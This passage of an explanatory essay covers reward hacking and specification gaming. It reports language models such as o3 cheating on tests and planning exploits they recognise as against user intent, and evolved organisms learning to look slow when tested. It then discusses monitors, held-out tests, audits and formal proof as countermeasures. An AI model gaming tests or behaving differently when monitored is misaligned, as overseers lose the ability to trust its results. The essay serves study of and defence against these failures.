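Rogero notes that further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable worked better, and much less of the other misbehaviour followed. This suggests that whether cheating on tests leads to other misbehaviour depends partly on whether the model learns to cheat with permission or against instructions. Researchers don't fully understand why this remedy works, and it has known gaps.

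Two other studies found a similar connection. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o, which had almost never tried to cheat, on 6,000 examples of code that passed tests dishonestly, and found that this caused some deceptive behaviour on unrelated tasks. Beigi and colleagues asked models at different stages of training to explain how a test could be fooled. Models that were better at this were also more misaligned on other measures. This correlation is weaker evidence, because two things that both increase during training will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

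### What a passed test leaves open

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Training favours systems that behave well on the training problems, so if two goals lead to the same behaviour on all of them, nobody can tell from the results which goal the system has. In the most worrying case, a system with a different goal does well in training because it expects to pursue that goal later.

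Even very simple systems can pass a test for the wrong reason. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which small neural networks had to learn by experience which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so some networks did extremely well by eating every second object and ignoring nearly everything they could sense. Their scores did not distinguish them from networks that had learned which objects were food. The researchers fixed this by randomizing the order, so that the two strategies gave different results.

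Candidates can also come to behave differently when tested. Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind Avida, wanted to study digital organisms without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms' copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. They had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs he always used in the test.

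Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment, but the organisms still got faster. Some performed the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time, which gave them a chance of looking slow during the test. He finally stopped the speedup by tracking the copying rates of whole lineages in the main environment. The organisms evolved to evade the test through selection alone, without understanding it, because fast organisms survived only if they looked slow when tested.

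Researchers can ask a language model directly about the designer's intentions. METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. The model answered no every time, so it had planned to cheat even though it could identify the plan as contrary to the user's intention. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so part of the cheating may reflect a misunderstanding.

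According to Rogero, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When these conflicted, the model strongly favoured what the grading program would reward, and more so as its training progressed. This is evidence of a tendency across many situations, but it does not establish that o3 has a single underlying goal.

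Training with a good checker may not permanently stop a model from cheating either. When Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed tests with complete ones during training, the cheating largely stopped, but it returned quickly when they brought the flawed tests back. Throughout the period with complete tests, the model could still explain how to fool the flawed ones.

### Patching and monitoring

The usual response to an exploit is to correct the checker and search again, which often works. The researchers who evolved programs, for example, eventually got working repairs by closing one loophole after another. But a designer can't know how many loopholes remain. Physicists searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms first got one with all the atoms in the same place. They corrected their model, got a result that broke a different law of physics, and gave up. When Beigi and colleagues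 blocked some of the flaws in their tests, the model exploited the remaining ones.

The Qwen Team, which develops language models at the Chinese company Alibaba, concludes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that a checker has to keep improving as the generator improves. The team added a monitor that examined how a model reached each solution and penalised suspicious methods, such as looking up the published fix. Another model regularly reviewed recent attempts for new tricks, which the team then added to the monitor's list.

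These are the average results on three sets of programming tasks:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no cheating detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, cheating detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A designer who looked only at the total would have chosen the model that cheated. The improvement is impressive but may be smaller than it appears, because the monitor that helped train the model also classified which solutions were honest. Any trick it missed would count as an honest success.

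METR warns that penalising the exploits a monitor detects can make things worse. The penalty removes the advantage only from cheating that the monitor can detect, much as Ofria's test left only the fast organisms that looked slow. METR would rather use the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring program and then fix it, so that the exploit no longer raises the score even when undetected.

Changing how the checker evaluates results can also help. The Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, at first with judges that looked at the code and screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. Training with a judge that operated the finished page in a browser gave better results, and the code stayed about the same length.

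Deng and colleagues propose a way to delay exploitation when designers can't find every flaw. Their simulator learns from a few small training runs and predicts when exploitation will become dominant in a larger one. Its typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five full runs of the same kind. They used it to choose an order of problems that let training continue for almost twice as long before exploitation became dominant. The method doesn't prevent exploitation, however, and the simulator can learn only from exploits that somebody can already detect.

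### Held-out tests and human audit

A designer can keep some tests away from the search and use them only on the final candidate. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut the rate of successful cheating almost to zero, partly because a program that has never seen the wrong answer needed to pass a test can match it only by luck. Hiding the tests also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance and prevented tampering, but the models could still write programs that treated particular tests as special cases.

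Held-out tests are good at exposing a candidate that has adapted to particular questions. They don't help if they leave out the same thing the original checker did. For example, a second test of the thick lens would miss the same flaw if it also measured only optical performance. Held-out tests also lose their value if the designer keeps searching until a candidate passes them, because they have then become part of the checker.

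People can notice things that nobody thought to include in a test. In one of Lehman and colleagues' cases, a search inferred the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, and its results scored very well on a standard measure. An expert saw at once that nobody experienced with such data would accept them. But people can also be fooled. Rogero mentions a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which looked like success to the person judging it.

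Auditors can rarely check everything by hand, so they need a way to choose what to examine. METR compared two methods on runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet: examining unusually high scores, and using a language model to flag suspicious behaviour. Both methods found the same two exploits, the language model found two more, and the high scores revealed one more. If the methods' mistakes were independent, the likeliest total would be about six, so only one exploit would have escaped both. But an exploit that is hard to detect with one method is probably hard to detect with the other, and METR thinks its counts may be far too low.

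Audits also get harder as tasks become more complex. Zhong and colleagues found that language models detected 86–89% of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42–65% on tasks from real software projects. METR expects human reviewers to find it increasingly hard to tell a clever solution from an exploit. Audits are also of little use if they come too late, as in Wiener's example of the factory owner.

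### Certificates and formal proof

An exact certificate removes faulty measurement, and running the checker where the generator can't reach it also prevents tampering. The Qwen Team's claim that no fixed checker can stay effective as generators improve is therefore too strong for problems with certificates, though it may well be true of the software tasks the team studied.

Formal proof extends this guarantee to many more problems, but not yet to every proof people would like to check. Georgiev and colleagues used an AI system to translate into Lean one of their proofs about Kakeya sets in three dimensions. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too difficult for the system, so the researchers checked them by hand.

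Even a perfect proof checker can't detect an omission in the statement being proved. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty list-sorting program. Their tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order. The search produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. A proof assistant could correctly certify that this program's output is in order for every possible input.

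The missing condition is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. If the statement includes both conditions, a proof rules out the empty list and every other wrong answer, including ones that nobody had imagined. It would still allow a program that took a century to finish. Formal proof therefore still requires human judgment, but only about what to include in the statement. The statement for sorting takes two lines, but nobody knows how to write one for the society that Ashby wanted.
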